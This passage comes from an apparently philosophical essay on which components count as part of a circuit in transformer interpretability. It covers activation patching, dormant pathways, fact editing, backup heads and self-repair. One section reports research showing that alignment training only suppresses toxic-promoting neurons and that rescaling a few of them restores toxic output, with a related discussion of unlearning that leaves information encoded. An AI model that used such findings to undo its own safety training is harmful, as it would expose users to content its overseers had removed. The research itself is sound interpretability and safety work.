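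Researchers seldom say what they think makes a component part of a circuit. Heimersheim and Nanda report that in much of the literature a circuit is a collection of components responsible for a behaviour, usually with no claim that it is the smallest such collection. Mueller and colleagues define a mechanism as a causal chain from input to output, which is close to the betweenness theory, but observe that researchers do not hold themselves to that definition and often leave their causal units undefined. Patching fits the betweenness theory well, but few people who use patching have endorsed the theory.

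### Dormant pathways

When the component is a direction in the activity of many units, a patch can work for the wrong reason. Patching along a direction *v* of length 1 replaces only the part of the activity *h* that lies along *v*:

*h*_patched = *h* + (*v*·*h*′ − *v*·*h*)*v*

Here *h*′ is the activity in the other run. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, give an example with three hidden units. An input *x* produces *h* = (*x*, 0, *x*), and the output is 0·*h*₁ + 2·*h*₂ + 1·*h*₃, which equals *x*. Only *h*₃ carries the signal, because *h*₁ varies but is disconnected from the output, and *h*₂ is connected but dormant (always 0).

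The direction halfway between *h*₁ and *h*₂ is *v* = (1/√2, 1/√2, 0). Patching along *v* from a run with input 5 into a run with input 1 changes the activity from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), so the output becomes 2·2 + 1 = 5. Copying *h*₃ instead would have produced the same output.

This is a counterexample to the 2021 criterion if directions can be parts. The activity along *v* varies with the input, copying it between runs in either direction changes the output, and every copied value comes from an ordinary run, so all four clauses hold. Matching fails only for *h*₂, which is never 2 in an ordinary run, and a researcher who regards *v* as the component has no reason to check *h*₂.

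Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 small. The MLP in layer 8 sits between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers, and ablations had suggested that it contributes little. They used distributed alignment search, which trains a direction so that patching along it has a desired effect. They patched between sentences with the two names in opposite order. The table gives the average fall in the logit difference. A fall of more than 100% means that the model, on average, prefers the wrong name.

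| Place | Patch all the activity | Patch the trained direction | Patch the direction without its disconnected part |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP in layer 8 | −8% | 46.7% | 13.5% |
| Residual stream after layer 8 | 123.6% | 140.7% | 127.5% |

In the residual stream, "disconnected" means unreadable by the three name movers. The residual-stream direction kept nearly all its effect, whereas the MLP direction lost most of it. An even more effective direction existed in the MLP after its weights were replaced with random numbers, so the existence of such a direction is no evidence about what the MLP had learned to do.

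In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), a group that includes the inventors of distributed alignment search, reject the word "illusion" and regard such directions as real facts about distributed representations. They also doubt that the MLP result was strong enough to need explaining, since the patch made the model switch names only 4.2% of the time. Makelov and colleagues had argued that three components with effects of that size would switch the answer reliably.

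Wu and colleagues' main technical objection is that the test for disconnected parts also rejects *h*₃, the unit that determines the output. They calculate that *h*₃ keeps only 20% of its effect without its disconnected part. That figure depends on not rescaling the remaining direction to length 1. If one rescales it, as Makelov and colleagues did in their experiments, *h*₃ keeps its full effect, but so does *v*. The test cannot distinguish them in this example because a single output has only one connected direction. It is more informative in GPT-2 small, where the MLP writes to 768 dimensions.

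Both sides accept the arithmetic. Makelov and colleagues also concede that, in rotated coordinates, *v* could count as the unit that carries the signal, while the other two would become a disconnected unit and a dormant one. Whether *v* belongs to the mechanism therefore depends on which directions count as candidate parts. A circuit made of heads and MLPs avoids this problem. Copying the whole MLP's activity did not reproduce the effect, so the successful patch along one direction does not justify including that MLP. Makelov and colleagues recommend that, for circuits made of directions, researchers search the residual stream, which all information at a position must pass through, and check which components write and read the direction.

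### Where a fact is stored and where an edit works

If patching identifies the layer that stores a fact, that layer should be a good place to change the fact. Hase and colleagues tested this on 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters. They used patching to trace each fact, then used ROME, an editing method that changes the weights of one MLP, to make the model give a false answer. Edits to layer 6, the usual layer to edit, were slightly less successful when tracing had found more of the fact there (*r* = −0.13). The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

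Tracing may have added little to the predictions partly because the edits nearly always worked. The average score was 99% in layer 6 and above 96% in every other layer tested except the last, so there was little variation within a layer to predict. But tracing also added at most 3.2 percentage points with other editing methods, or when the goal was to erase or strengthen facts instead of replacing them.

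Dormant pathways offer an explanation. Makelov and colleagues showed that a ROME edit has almost the same effect as an intervention along one direction in the MLP's activity, across a range of layers in the related model GPT2-XL. When they removed the disconnected part of that direction, the intervention had almost no effect. An edit can therefore open a new route through a layer that never stored the fact.

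Hase and colleagues seem right to conclude that tracing and editing test different things. Editing shows what a layer can do once its weights are changed, but whether the layer belongs to a circuit depends on what it does with its existing weights. The poor correlation between tracing and editing results is therefore not strong evidence against patching as a test of membership. For the same reason, a successful edit supports a proposed circuit less than researchers may think.

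### Copying weights instead of activity

A component's activity can matter even if the component does not itself implement the ability. A late head might only collect and pass on what earlier neurons have worked out, yet copying its activity would restore the behaviour. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Patching*, try to separate the two by copying a component's parameters. They start with a base model and a version of it with further training, for example in following instructions. They then move one head's or neuron's weights from the trained model into the base model and keep the prompt the same. The effect of component *c* is the average over prompts of

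(*F*(base model with *c*'s trained weights) − *F*(base model)) / (*F*(trained model) − *F*(base model))

*F* measures how closely an internal state of the model matches the direction associated with following the instruction. The activation version instead copies *c*'s activity from the trained model, which also carries over the effects of training in all earlier layers. Comparing the two scores led to a hierarchy in which components in shallow layers seem to carry the trained ability, heads in the middle layers gather and route it, and later components turn it into text.

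This is a good reason not to infer from a patch that a component stores an ability, but it is no reason to exclude the component from the circuit. In the worm, a neuron that only relays the signal from touch neurons to muscles still belongs to the mechanism for the retreat. Weight patching may also miss genuine components. If further training taught a model to use an induction head it already had, the head's weights might hardly change, and copying them would then have little or no effect.

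### Stating the assumptions

Two position papers from 2026 argue that researchers should state the assumptions behind their causal claims. Joshi and colleagues compared the wording of 186 claims in 50 papers with the kind of evidence behind each. About half could be read as claiming more than the evidence supports, such as a claim to have found "the" circuit based on a patching result. The comparison depends on how one reads verbs such as "encodes", and Joshi and colleagues attribute the gap more to unsettled terminology than to unreliable findings.

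Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, list three assumptions behind activation patching:

- The proposed circuit includes every causal pathway for the behaviour.
- Patching does not activate parallel pathways that are normally dormant.
- The metric captures the behaviour of interest.

The second assumption fails in Makelov and colleagues' example. The first is necessary for claiming to have found the whole circuit, but not for claiming that one head belongs to it.

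None of the ten papers that Lin and Liu examined had a section on such assumptions. They report the same for a set of 30, but the coders had only the abstracts and basic details such as the venue, so they could not have seen such a section in the body of a paper. The smaller audit is better evidence on this point, although Lin and Liu chose its papers deliberately and used only one coder.

They propose that a paper should state whether its claim is causal, name the strategy that supports it, list its assumptions, test or stress at least one, and explain what would change if the assumptions failed. These rules would make patching studies easier to criticise, but they would not settle what belongs to a circuit, because none of them requires a definition of membership. Two researchers could state the same assumptions, agree that *k* scores 0 in both directions, and still disagree about whether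 *k* is a component.

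## Experiments that change the behaviour and observe the components

Ablation and patching change a component and measure the effect on the behaviour. Craver's criterion also requires the reverse experiment, in which changing the behaviour changes the component. Neuroscientists do this kind of experiment whenever they give someone a task and record from the brain. To interpret the recording, they need to know how a change in a whole could change one of its parts.

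### An ordinary cause plus constitution

When Hal starts a tennis match, his muscle cells take up more glucose. In *Top-down causation without top-down causes*, Craver and Bechtel (2007) explain this change without treating his playing as its cause, because what the cells do is part of the playing. Nerve signals reach the muscles, which break down ATP, the molecule that powers contraction, into ADP. The extra ADP allows the breakdown of glucose to proceed, so the cells use more of it. Each step is an ordinary cause at a single level, and the only link between levels is that the nerve signals are part of playing tennis. Craver and Bechtel call this combination of causation and constitution a mechanistically mediated effect.

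They treat apparent bottom-up causes in the same way. If a general has a heart attack, the heart stops supplying the other tissues, and they stop functioning. This loss of function is the general's death, not a separate event that causes it.

Some parts are less involved in what the whole does. When a vendor pushes a cart to the corner, the hot dogs move only because they are inside it. Craver and Bechtel describe such parts as carried along for the ride, whereas Hal's cells are "enlisted in the ride".

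They argue against causes between levels partly because the relation between a part and the whole is symmetric. Changing either one changes the other, whereas an experimenter can't usually change a cause by changing its effect. They concede that none of their arguments is decisive.

In *Causation at different levels*, Fazekas (2011) objects that mechanistic explanation has to treat higher-level causal connections as identical to connections among the parts, so at best it would show that downward causation does not exist, not make it intelligible. Craver and Bechtel could accept most of this, since they deny that there are top-down causes. In *Mechanisms and Downward Causation*, Kistler accepts their division of apparent downward causation into a causal and a non-causal component, but argues that constitution is not identity and that the analysis also needs the concept of a partial constraint.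 He allows causal influence between levels as long as it takes time.

These disputes make little difference to which parts belong. In each version, the experimenter starts the behaviour, and ordinary causes then change the part. That explains how the part changed, but not whether the change contributes to the behaviour. For example, Hal's face also turns red during the match, but the redness is a sterile effect.

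### Changing the prompt

The analysis fits a transformer well. Replacing the second "John" with "Mary" changes the numbers that encode that token, and so already changes part of the process. Those numbers then affect heads in later layers, and the researcher records which heads' outputs change. Craver and colleagues regard experiments that prevent the behaviour as the control condition for experiments like this.

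As the toy network showed, such recordings cannot distinguish the idle unit *c* from the working unit *a*, and in a real transformer most heads respond at least slightly to a changed name. Craver and Bechtel similarly consider brain imaging only provisional evidence that a region contributes to a task, until researchers find that the region is closely integrated with the rest of the system.

Baumgartner and Casini distinguish changing an input from changing the relation between inputs and outputs. If the phenomenon is that relation, recording which attention heads respond to a new prompt does not test the top-down half of Craver's original criterion, because a new prompt changes only the input.

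### Changing the weights

To change how answers depend on prompts, a researcher has to change the network itself, usually by training it further. *The Neuroscience Lens*, a page on Mechanistic Validity, an unsigned project website, recommends training a model until it can no longer do the task with Mary and John, then checking whether the name mover heads have lost the structure that lets them copy names. According to the page, constitutive relevance requires this test, but researchers rarely run it.

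The page's argument starts from the fact that ablation is sudden. The model has no chance to adjust to the loss of a head, so a drop in performance might only mean that it could not reroute the computation at once. This worry is reasonable, but the way to address it is to remove the head, train the model again and see whether the behaviour returns, not to train the behaviour away.

The toy network shows why its results are hard to interpret. The output is *y* = *k* · *d* · max(*a*, *b*), and each change in the table makes it 0 for every input.

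| What training does | Units whose activity changes when *x* = 1 |
|---|---|
| Sets *k* to 0 | *k* |
| Stops *d* from copying *u*, leaving it at 0 | *d* |
| Stops *a* and *b* from copying *u*, leaving both at 0 | *a*, *b* |
| Stops *u* from copying the input, leaving it at 0 | *u*, *d*, *a*, *b*, *c* |
| Disconnects the output from the units | None |

Each of the five working units stays the same in at least one row, and the idle unit *c* changes in one. A change in a unit is therefore weak evidence for including it, and the lack of a change is no evidence against including it. In the last row, the behaviour disappears without any unit changing, so an experimenter who counts only units as components would find none.

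Training is also a fat-handed intervention, since it normally adjusts every unfrozen weight. Freezing everything except one head would narrow the intervention, but would also turn it into a bottom-up experiment on that head.

Training the behaviour away many times, with different data and random seeds, would provide better evidence. A researcher could then look for a set of components such that every run changed at least one of them. The no de-coupling theory defines constitution by sets of this kind. The researcher would also have to train copies of the model on something unrelated for the same number of steps, because any training may change the components as much.

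### Components before and after training

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson et al., 2022) describes a component and a behaviour that appear together during ordinary training. The researchers measured how much better a model predicts tokens late in a text than tokens near its beginning, which indicates how much it uses the earlier text. In models with at least two layers, this ability improved abruptly early in training, during the same short period in which induction heads formed. Ordinary one-layer models, which cannot form induction heads, showed no comparable improvement.

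Many other things change during training, so the timing alone is weak evidence. Olsson and colleagues therefore altered the architecture to make induction heads easier to form. The jump then came earlier in two-layer models and also occurred in one-layer models. This is much better evidence, but it supports only the bottom-up half of the criterion, because they changed the components' opportunity to form and observed the behaviour. The dual-route research of 2025 found other heads that copy meanings, so induction heads are only part of how models use earlier text.

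Fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower set of examples, can improve a behaviour without replacing its circuit. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash et al., 2024) compared the language model Llama-7B with fine-tuned versions of it on a task that required recalling which object was in a given box. Versions trained on arithmetic did better than the original but used largely the same circuit. Copying the activity of the circuit's heads from a fine-tuned model into the original improved the original's answers. Fine-tuning had changed the components' activity along with the behaviour, but the circuit still consisted of mostly the same components.

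Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, argue that such results may not apply when a model begins by doing badly. They fine-tuned three models, with 1.4 to 6.7 billion parameters, on five kinds of mathematical problem that the models initially found hard. At successive checkpoints, they used gradients to estimate the importance of each connection and kept the top 5% as the circuit. They measured the rate of change as

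Δ = (1/*n*) Σ (Δ*s* / *S*₀) × 100%

where Δ*s* is the number of nodes or connections that changed between one checkpoint and the next, *S*₀ is the number in the initial circuit, and the sum runs over *n* such steps. In the three tasks they highlight, the rate for connections was two to three times the rate for nodes. New nodes appeared mostly in the middle and later layers, and the shallow layers barely changed.

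The way circuits are drawn may explain part of the difference between nodes and connections. A node stays in the circuit as long as at least one of its connections does, so a search can replace many connections without adding or removing a node. The change in connections is still informative, because training can alter a mechanism by rerouting signals between the same heads, much as in the last row of the toy network's table.

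It is harder to say which behaviour the circuits from before fine-tuning explain. Most had a faithfulness above 80%, but they were faithful to models that usually gave wrong answers. The first circuit in each series therefore explains how a model fails at a problem, and the last explains how it succeeds. The connections and the behaviour changed over the same period, but this does not show that any particular connection belongs to either mechanism.

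Wang, Hu and colleagues also used their results to improve LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains small matrices that modify a model's existing weights. They gave more capacity to the layers whose connections had changed most, which improved performance by an average of 2.46% over standard LoRA with a similar number of trainable parameters. This result identifies good layers to train, but training a layer can change a behaviour that the layer did not previously produce, as the experiments on editing facts showed.

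### Behaviours that training suppresses

Training can also remove a behaviour without removing the components that produced it. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-2 medium on pairs of continuations to prefer harmless ones to toxic ones. They had already identified MLP neurons whose outputs promote toxic words. After training, the model produced much less toxic text, but the weights of those neurons had barely changed. Small changes elsewhere had shifted the residual stream so that it activated the neurons less. When Lee and colleagues increased the input weights of a few of these neurons, the model produced toxic text again.

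Whether the components changed with the behaviour depends on what counts as a change. Their activity fell, so they pass Craver's top-down test, which concerns what a part does. But their weights barely changed, so they would fail the test that Mechanistic Validity proposes for name mover heads, which checks whether the heads have lost their copying structure. The experiment is a good reason to prefer Craver's version, because the neurons could hardly have restored the toxic text if they played no part in producing it.

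Later work on unlearning, which trains a model to stop revealing particular information, suggests a similar pattern. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) compared models' internal states on the same inputs in five languages before and after unlearning, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two states point in the same direction. Similarity stayed very high through the first two-thirds of the layers, with a slightly larger drop for Chinese, and fell sharply in the later layers. The paper concludes that unlearning mainly redirects the output and leaves the earlier encoding of the information largely intact.

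That conclusion is plausible, but two states can have a cosine similarity close to 1 and still differ in the one direction that encodes a name or an address. The late layers must also differ somewhere if the models give different answers. The measurements cover the whole internal state at each layer, so they do not show which heads or neurons changed.

Cheng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Perspective and Circuit-Guided Difficulty Metric for Unlearning*, used circuits to predict which items would resist unlearning. They first found groups of items that were easy and hard to remove and identified a circuit for each group in the original model. They then scored every other item by how closely its own circuit resembled the two:

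difficulty = (1 − *s*_easy) / ((1 − *s*_easy) + (1 − *s*_hard))

Here *s*_easy and *s*_hard are the similarities to the easy and hard circuits, so a score near 1 predicts that an item will be hard to remove. On a set of invented author profiles, unlearning effectiveness averaged 57.8 for the standard selection, 43.7 for items with high scores and 61.1 for items with low scores. Hard items relied on longer paths closer to the output.

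This fits poorly with the multilingual study. If unlearning acts mainly on late layers, one might expect information that depends on late paths to be the easiest to remove. Measuring both circuits and internal states on the same items would help explain the discrepancy. To judge which components belong to a circuit, it is important to compare an item's circuit before and after unlearning, but Cheng and colleagues computed their scores only from circuits in the original model.

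Mechanistic Validity's claim that researchers rarely test the top-down direction is too broad. Researchers routinely change prompts and record the components, and several studies have compared components across training. The claim is more accurate for the experiment the paper proposes, in which a researcher maps a circuit, trains away the behaviour and examines each supposed member of the circuit. Lee and colleagues came closest to this experiment, working with individual neurons. The other researchers mostly studied how a circuit or a model's internal states changed overall, and did not use the change to decide whether a doubtful component belonged to the circuit.

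### Standing conditions in a network

Craver and Bechtel mention that biologists used covariation to choose between parts of a cell. Cells that secreted more contained more microsomes, small particles in the cell fluid, but not more mitochondria. Biologists took this as a clue that microsomes belonged to the mechanism of protein synthesis, and left mitochondria out. But mitochondria supply much of the energy needed to make proteins. Like a standing condition, they help keep the process going without varying along with it.

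The clearest counterpart in a network to a bicycle's bottom bracket is a bias, a constant that a layer adds regardless of the input. Overwriting a bias may ruin the network's answers, but changing the prompt cannot alter it. The top-down test therefore excludes the bias, as it does the bottom bracket.

Changing the weights, which manipulates the phenomenon in Baumgartner and Casini's sense, may reveal components that varying the prompt cannot. Unit *k* in the toy network, for example, works like a bias. No input changes it, but training can abolish the behaviour by setting *k* to 0.

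Normalisation is a less clear case. Before a layer of GPT-2 small reads the residual stream, the network rescales its values to a standard spread. The rule is the same for every prompt, but the scaling factor depends on the values, so it usually changes a little when the prompt does. Normalisation therefore passes the top-down test if the component is the activity of rescaling by a particular amount, but not if the component is the rule.

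Every task uses some of the early layers. Mechanistic Validity gives the example of the residual stream in the first layer, and excludes it from the circuit for any particular task because removing it damages everything the model does. But the top-down test doesn't justify this exclusion. Swapping one name for another changes the early residual stream at the name's position more directly than it changes any later head, and erasing that stream changes the answer, so the stream passes both halves of Craver's criterion. The same is true of the first MLP in GPT-2 small, the only MLP that Wang, Variengien and colleagues could not ablate on its own without serious damage to the task.

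A researcher could exclude these early stages by comparing tasks instead of prompts. Brain imaging studies often subtract the activity during a control task to remove whatever both tasks require. A researcher could likewise compare the sentence about Mary and John with one that uses the same names but calls for a different kind of answer. This would remove much of the early processing of the names, but it would also remove any induction head that was equally active in both sentences, even if that head helped to produce both answers.

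Another option is to include biases and shared early processing in the circuit diagram but list them separately from the other components. A reader could then see what the behaviour depends on without treating all of it as part of how the network predicts "Mary" rather than "John".

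## Experiments on several components at once: redundancy and self-repair

Removing one of a person's two kidneys usually makes no difference because the other takes over, though Craver, Glennan and Povich add in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited* that the loss matters when the body is under heavy strain. Disabling both kidneys would reveal what they do, and redundant parts of a neural network likewise need to be disabled together to show their function.

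### Joint removals in the toy network

In the toy network, *y* = *k* · *d* · max(*a*, *b*), and unit *c* carries the same signal as *a* and *b* but feeds into nothing. When the input is 1, removing *a*, *b*, *c* or *e* alone leaves the output at 1. Removing two of them changes the output only if the two are *a* and *b*.

| Units removed at *x* = 1 | Output |
|---|---|
| *a* and *b* | 0 |
| *a* and *c* | 1 |
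| *b* and *c* | 1 |
| *e* and any one of the others | 1 |

So joint removal distinguishes *a* from *c*, which single removals could not do. Joint stimulation also distinguishes them, because when the input is 0, switching on *d* and *a* together produces an output of 1, but switching on *d* and *c* together does not.

A joint effect is informative only in comparison with the separate effects. Removing *u* and *c* together also stops the output, but *u* does that by itself. Let δ be the fall in the output when a set of units is removed. The interaction between two units is

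*I*ₐᵦ = δₐᵦ − δₐ − δᵦ

This is 1 − 0 − 0 = 1 for *a* and *b*, but 0 for *a* and *c*, and 0 for *u* and *c*. Two indispensable units have a negative interaction because disabling either one already stops the output. For *u* and *d*, it is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1.

Cancellation also produces negative interactions. In the six-unit network of Hadad and colleagues, *v*₂ and *v*₃ cancel each other out. Removing only one of them makes the network give wrong answers, while removing both restores the right ones. Removing units one at a time can therefore make both look essential, even though the network does equally well without the pair.

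Testing every combination of heads soon becomes impossible as the sets get larger, so a researcher needs some idea of which heads to remove together. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 triples. The name movers and backups total 11 heads, and there are about nine quadrillion sets of that size.

### Backup heads in GPT-2 small

Wang and colleagues removed the three name mover heads and looked for heads that began to do more. They found eight, the backup name movers. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured how well the backups compensate. On their prompts, removing the name movers lowered the logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the backups' direct contribution to it rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing all 11 heads did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the separate effects.

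Gong and colleagues then turned this into a general search. The researcher supplies a set S of components already known to matter, and the method scores every other component *u* by

comp*ᵤ*(S) = (effect of removing *u* when S is already gone) − (effect of removing *u* from the intact network)

The effect measures how much the whole distribution over next tokens changes. The method needs two measurements per candidate plus two shared ones, so 284 measurements were enough to test the 141 heads other than the name movers.

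They assessed the ranking by the probability that a randomly chosen backup head scores higher than a randomly chosen other head. This probability was 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best score that used only the intact network. When they instead removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage at similar depths, it fell to 0.40, slightly worse than guessing.

To check that the backups repair the answer, Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and froze the backups at their normal outputs, so that they couldn't respond. This lowered the logit difference by a further 0.57. Freezing the eight heads the method ranked highest lowered it by 0.90, which suggests that some heads outside the original list of backups also contribute to the repair.

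They also compared how a circuit and the whole network respond to losing the name movers. The responses differed by 0.47 for a circuit without backups, 0.30 for the documented circuit and 0.24 for a circuit with the method's top eight heads added. Adding heads chosen only for their large effect after the removal reduced the difference to 0.18, even though removing those heads resembled removing the documented backups much less than removing the method's heads did. A circuit can therefore match the network's response well without containing the heads that produce it.

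The evidence beyond this task is weaker. The score agreed with a direct measure of repair in eleven of twelve tests on four types of head, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12.

### Self-repair in larger models

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found similar compensation in a language model with seven billion parameters. They used 1,209 prompts about facts, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. For each prompt, they replaced one layer's output with that layer's output on other prompts, then measured how much every later layer contributed directly to the score of the model's preferred answer.

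After McGrath and colleagues ablated an attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more. Late MLPs, which normally lower the score of the leading answer, lowered it less. In the middle layers, the two changes together restored about 70% of the lost score. Wang and colleagues had suggested that backups result from training with dropout, but McGrath and colleagues' model had been trained without it.

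The two changes have different implications for whether a component belongs to the circuit. McGrath and colleagues illustrate this with a component *x* that copies an input *u*, and an output *y* = *x* + *f*, where *f* is the contribution of a later component. If *f* = −*x*, the later component erases whatever *x* writes, and *y* is always 0. If *f* is 0 when *x* works and *u* when *x* fails, the later component replaces *x*, and *y* always equals *u*. Removing *x* doesn't change *y* in either case, so the researcher has to record what the later component does to tell replacement from erasure.

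In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) extended the work to single heads and ordinary text, using up to a million tokens per model. They defined self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect on that logit. If a head adds 0.5 to the logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3.

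Some of this repair involves no backup at all. Before computing the logits, the network divides the residual stream by a factor *S* that grows with the stream's size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the network divides by a smaller factor *S*′ and amplifies everything that remains:

Δlogit = (*S*/*S*′ − 1) · logit + (*S*/*S*′) · ΔDE

Here ΔDE is the change in the head's direct effect. Suppose the logit is 10, the head contributes 0.5, and *S*/*S*′ is 1.02. The logit then falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5, even though no other component has changed its output.

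Rushing and Nanda estimated that normalisation offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat this figure as a rough indication. Later heads and MLPs do the rest of the repair. In Llama-7B, the last layer has 11,008 neurons, yet the one that compensated most made up for at least a tenth of one head's effect in over 40% of cases. Many such neurons normally cancel part of the head's effect, and they cancelled less of it when the head was ablated. The neurons that compensated differed from prompt to prompt, and the amount of repair varied widely, sometimes exceeding the original effect.

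The share of compensation due to normalisation also depends on the experiment. When Gong and colleagues held the normalisation factors fixed, the backup heads kept about 80% of their increase in importance. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* attributes to normalisation at most 4.5% of the compensation it checked. It replaced a signal with the signal for the opposite answer, which need not make the residual stream smaller.

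Rushing and Nanda think self-repair is less damaging to circuit research than it first appears. A few components usually matter far more than the rest, so they still stand out even when ablation understates their effects. This argument is reasonable for the most important heads, but the doubtful cases are borderline components, and Rushing and Nanda accept that self-repair could lead researchers to include or exclude these wrongly.

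### Switches or counterweights

A component that does more after an ablation may have switched on, or it may have been responding to the missing signal all along. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* tests this by changing the signal gradually. In four models that judged statements true or false, one or two neurons carried more than half of the verdict. The experiment set their signal to a dose *λ*, where 1 is the normal signal, 0 is none and −1 is the signal for the opposite answer. The contribution of a later component *r* to the verdict was close to a straight line:

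*E*ᵣ(*λ*) = own*ᵣ* + *γᵣλ*

If own*ᵣ* = 1 and *γᵣ* = −1, the component contributes 0 in a normal run and 1 when the signal is gone. Measurements at several doses show that its contribution increases steadily, whereas a single ablation would make it look like a backup that had just switched on.

Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. The slope was negative in 52 of these, meaning that the component worked against the signal. Lines fitted to three doses predicted the results at other doses fairly well, with *R*² between 0.65 and 0.91 depending on the model. On the task with Mary and John, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed the same linear pattern, and all seven worked against the signal.

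This is good evidence against a sudden switch in these cases. It does not cover all self-repair, because the main experiments used one task and components selected for promoting or suppressing words about truth. The line also fits only for doses between 1 and −1.

*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) found both kinds of compensation in Pythia-410M. As the experimenters removed ten retrieval heads, which copy information from earlier in the text, the backups' response grew and copy suppression fell towards zero. When they cut only the direct connections from the retrieval heads to later heads, the copy-suppression heads still responded but the backups did not. The backups' response therefore seems to require some effect of the removal beyond the loss of that direct input.

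### Does a silent backup belong?

Suppose we change the toy network so that *b* is on only when *u* is on and *a* is off. In undamaged runs *b* is always 0. If we remove *a*, *b* comes on and the output stays at 1. Unit *b* fails all three single-unit tests, as the useless unit *e* does, so both count as irrelevant under Craver's original rule. Gong and colleagues prove more generally that a perfectly dormant backup and an irrelevant component can have the same activity, gradient and single-ablation effect, so no score based on these can distinguish them.

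Leaving *b* out seems right for the behaviour of the undamaged network. But *b* belongs to the mechanism for a different phenomenon, the network's continuing to give the right answer when *a* fails, much as a spare wheel helps a driver get home only after a puncture. McGrath and colleagues leave open whether responsibility for an output lies with the layer that normally produces it or with the circuits that compensate. Researchers can answer this question once they specify whether the phenomenon includes runs in which the network is damaged.

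Unlike a spare wheel, both kidneys work all the time, as do *a* and *b* in the original toy network. The backup heads in GPT-2 small are more like kidneys, since they contributed 0.57 to the logit difference even with nothing removed. Rushing and Nanda add that these heads sometimes copy names in ordinary text. When the researchers gave the backups the residual stream that the name movers normally read, the backups began copying names too.

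### Causes that no single test finds

Philosophers call an effect overdetermined when it has several causes, each sufficient on its own. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, argues that interpretability researchers will systematically miss such causes because they rely on counterfactual dependence. An event E depends counterfactually on C if E would not have happened without C. The toy network's output would still have been 1 without *a* alone or without *b* alone, so it does not depend counterfactually on either.

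Counterfactual dependence is also not always transitive. Mueller uses an example from the philosopher Ned Hall, in which a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The ducking depends on the boulder, and the survival depends on the ducking, but the hiker would also have survived without the boulder. Self-repair has the same structure. Removing a name mover makes a backup contribute more, and the answer "Mary" then depends on the backup, but the model would have given the same answer with the name mover in place.

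If component A affects B and B affects C, then A is guaranteed to affect C when B lies on every route from A to C and A can make B take any of its values. Mueller thinks single heads and neurons rarely meet this condition, because so many routes run in parallel. Researchers therefore have to decide whether a component must affect the final answer to belong to the circuit, or whether affecting another member is enough.

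Mueller's experiment supports including some components of the second sort. An earlier circuit for continuing numbered lists in Pythia-70M contained a feature for "the next number" (a direction in the activity of layer 3) but no inputs to that feature. Mueller repeated the search, using the feature's activity as the outcome instead of the model's final prediction. The new search found features for particular numbers in the first layer, then for sequences of numbers, then for increasing sequences. It also found features for citations, which may have appeared only because the test data contained many of them. Including every local influence would make the circuit unreadable, so Mueller recommends testing candidates on more varied data.

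### AND, OR and ADDER gates

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, add a third kind of gate to the AND and OR gates that Heimersheim and Nanda used to explain patching results. In an ADDER gate, the receiving component sums its incoming signals, so each contributes its own share. Both noising and denoising find ADDER gates, but each finds only one of the other two kinds completely. Chen and colleagues therefore run both searches and assign connections found only by noising to AND gates, those found only by denoising to OR gates, and those found by both to ADDER gates. The two searches must be equally strict, or some ADDER connections will be misclassified.

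They also show that aiming for faithfulness leads to a different circuit than aiming for completeness. They call a circuit complete if removing it from the network destroys the behaviour.

| Gate | Smallest faithful circuit keeps | Smallest complete circuit keeps |
|---|---|---|
| AND | All its connections | Any one |
| OR | Any one | All its connections |
| ADDER | All its connections | All its connections |

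Searching for a small, faithful circuit therefore discards backups by design. In the toy network, a search that removes units one at a time keeps whichever of *a* and *b* it tries to remove second, so the result is not evidence of which unit belongs to the circuit.

Chen and colleagues assume that each gate feeds directly into the output. In the toy network, the OR of *a* and *b* instead feeds into an AND with *d*, so patching single units in both directions misses *a* and *b*. Real circuits have many layers, and gates that feed into other gates are probably common in them.

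### The four-point contrast

Interactions matter even between components that are not redundant. If patching a head raises the logit difference by 0.5, a circuit diagram seems to imply that the head would still contribute 0.5 after an earlier head changes. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan, 2026) shows that patching one head at a time cannot generally test this.

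Their argument starts with a head A that feeds a head B. Let the numbers *a* and *b* summarise the two outputs, with normal values *a*₀ and *b*₀, and suppose that the connection is affine, meaning that *b* = *ma* + *c*. If a researcher patches A, B recomputes its output, so the pair (*a*, *b*) stays on that line. If the researcher patches B, A keeps its normal value, so the pair stays on the line *a* = *a*₀. Now consider the term

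*g* = (*a* − *a*₀)(*b* − *ma* − *c*)

It is zero on both lines. Adding any multiple of *g* to a hypothesis about how the heads affect the answer therefore changes its predictions for joint patches but not for single patches.

Kadu and colleagues calculate how much of a hypothesis single patches leave undetermined. A cubic polynomial in *a* and *b* has ten coefficients. When only one head is patched, it reduces to a cubic in one variable, with four coefficients. The two reduced cubics share their value at the normal state, so single patches fix 4 + 4 − 1 = 7 quantities and leave three, or 30.0%, undetermined. With five heads, a cubic has 56 coefficients and single patches fix 16, which leaves 71.4% undetermined. Patching the heads jointly, with at least four values for each, would determine every coefficient.

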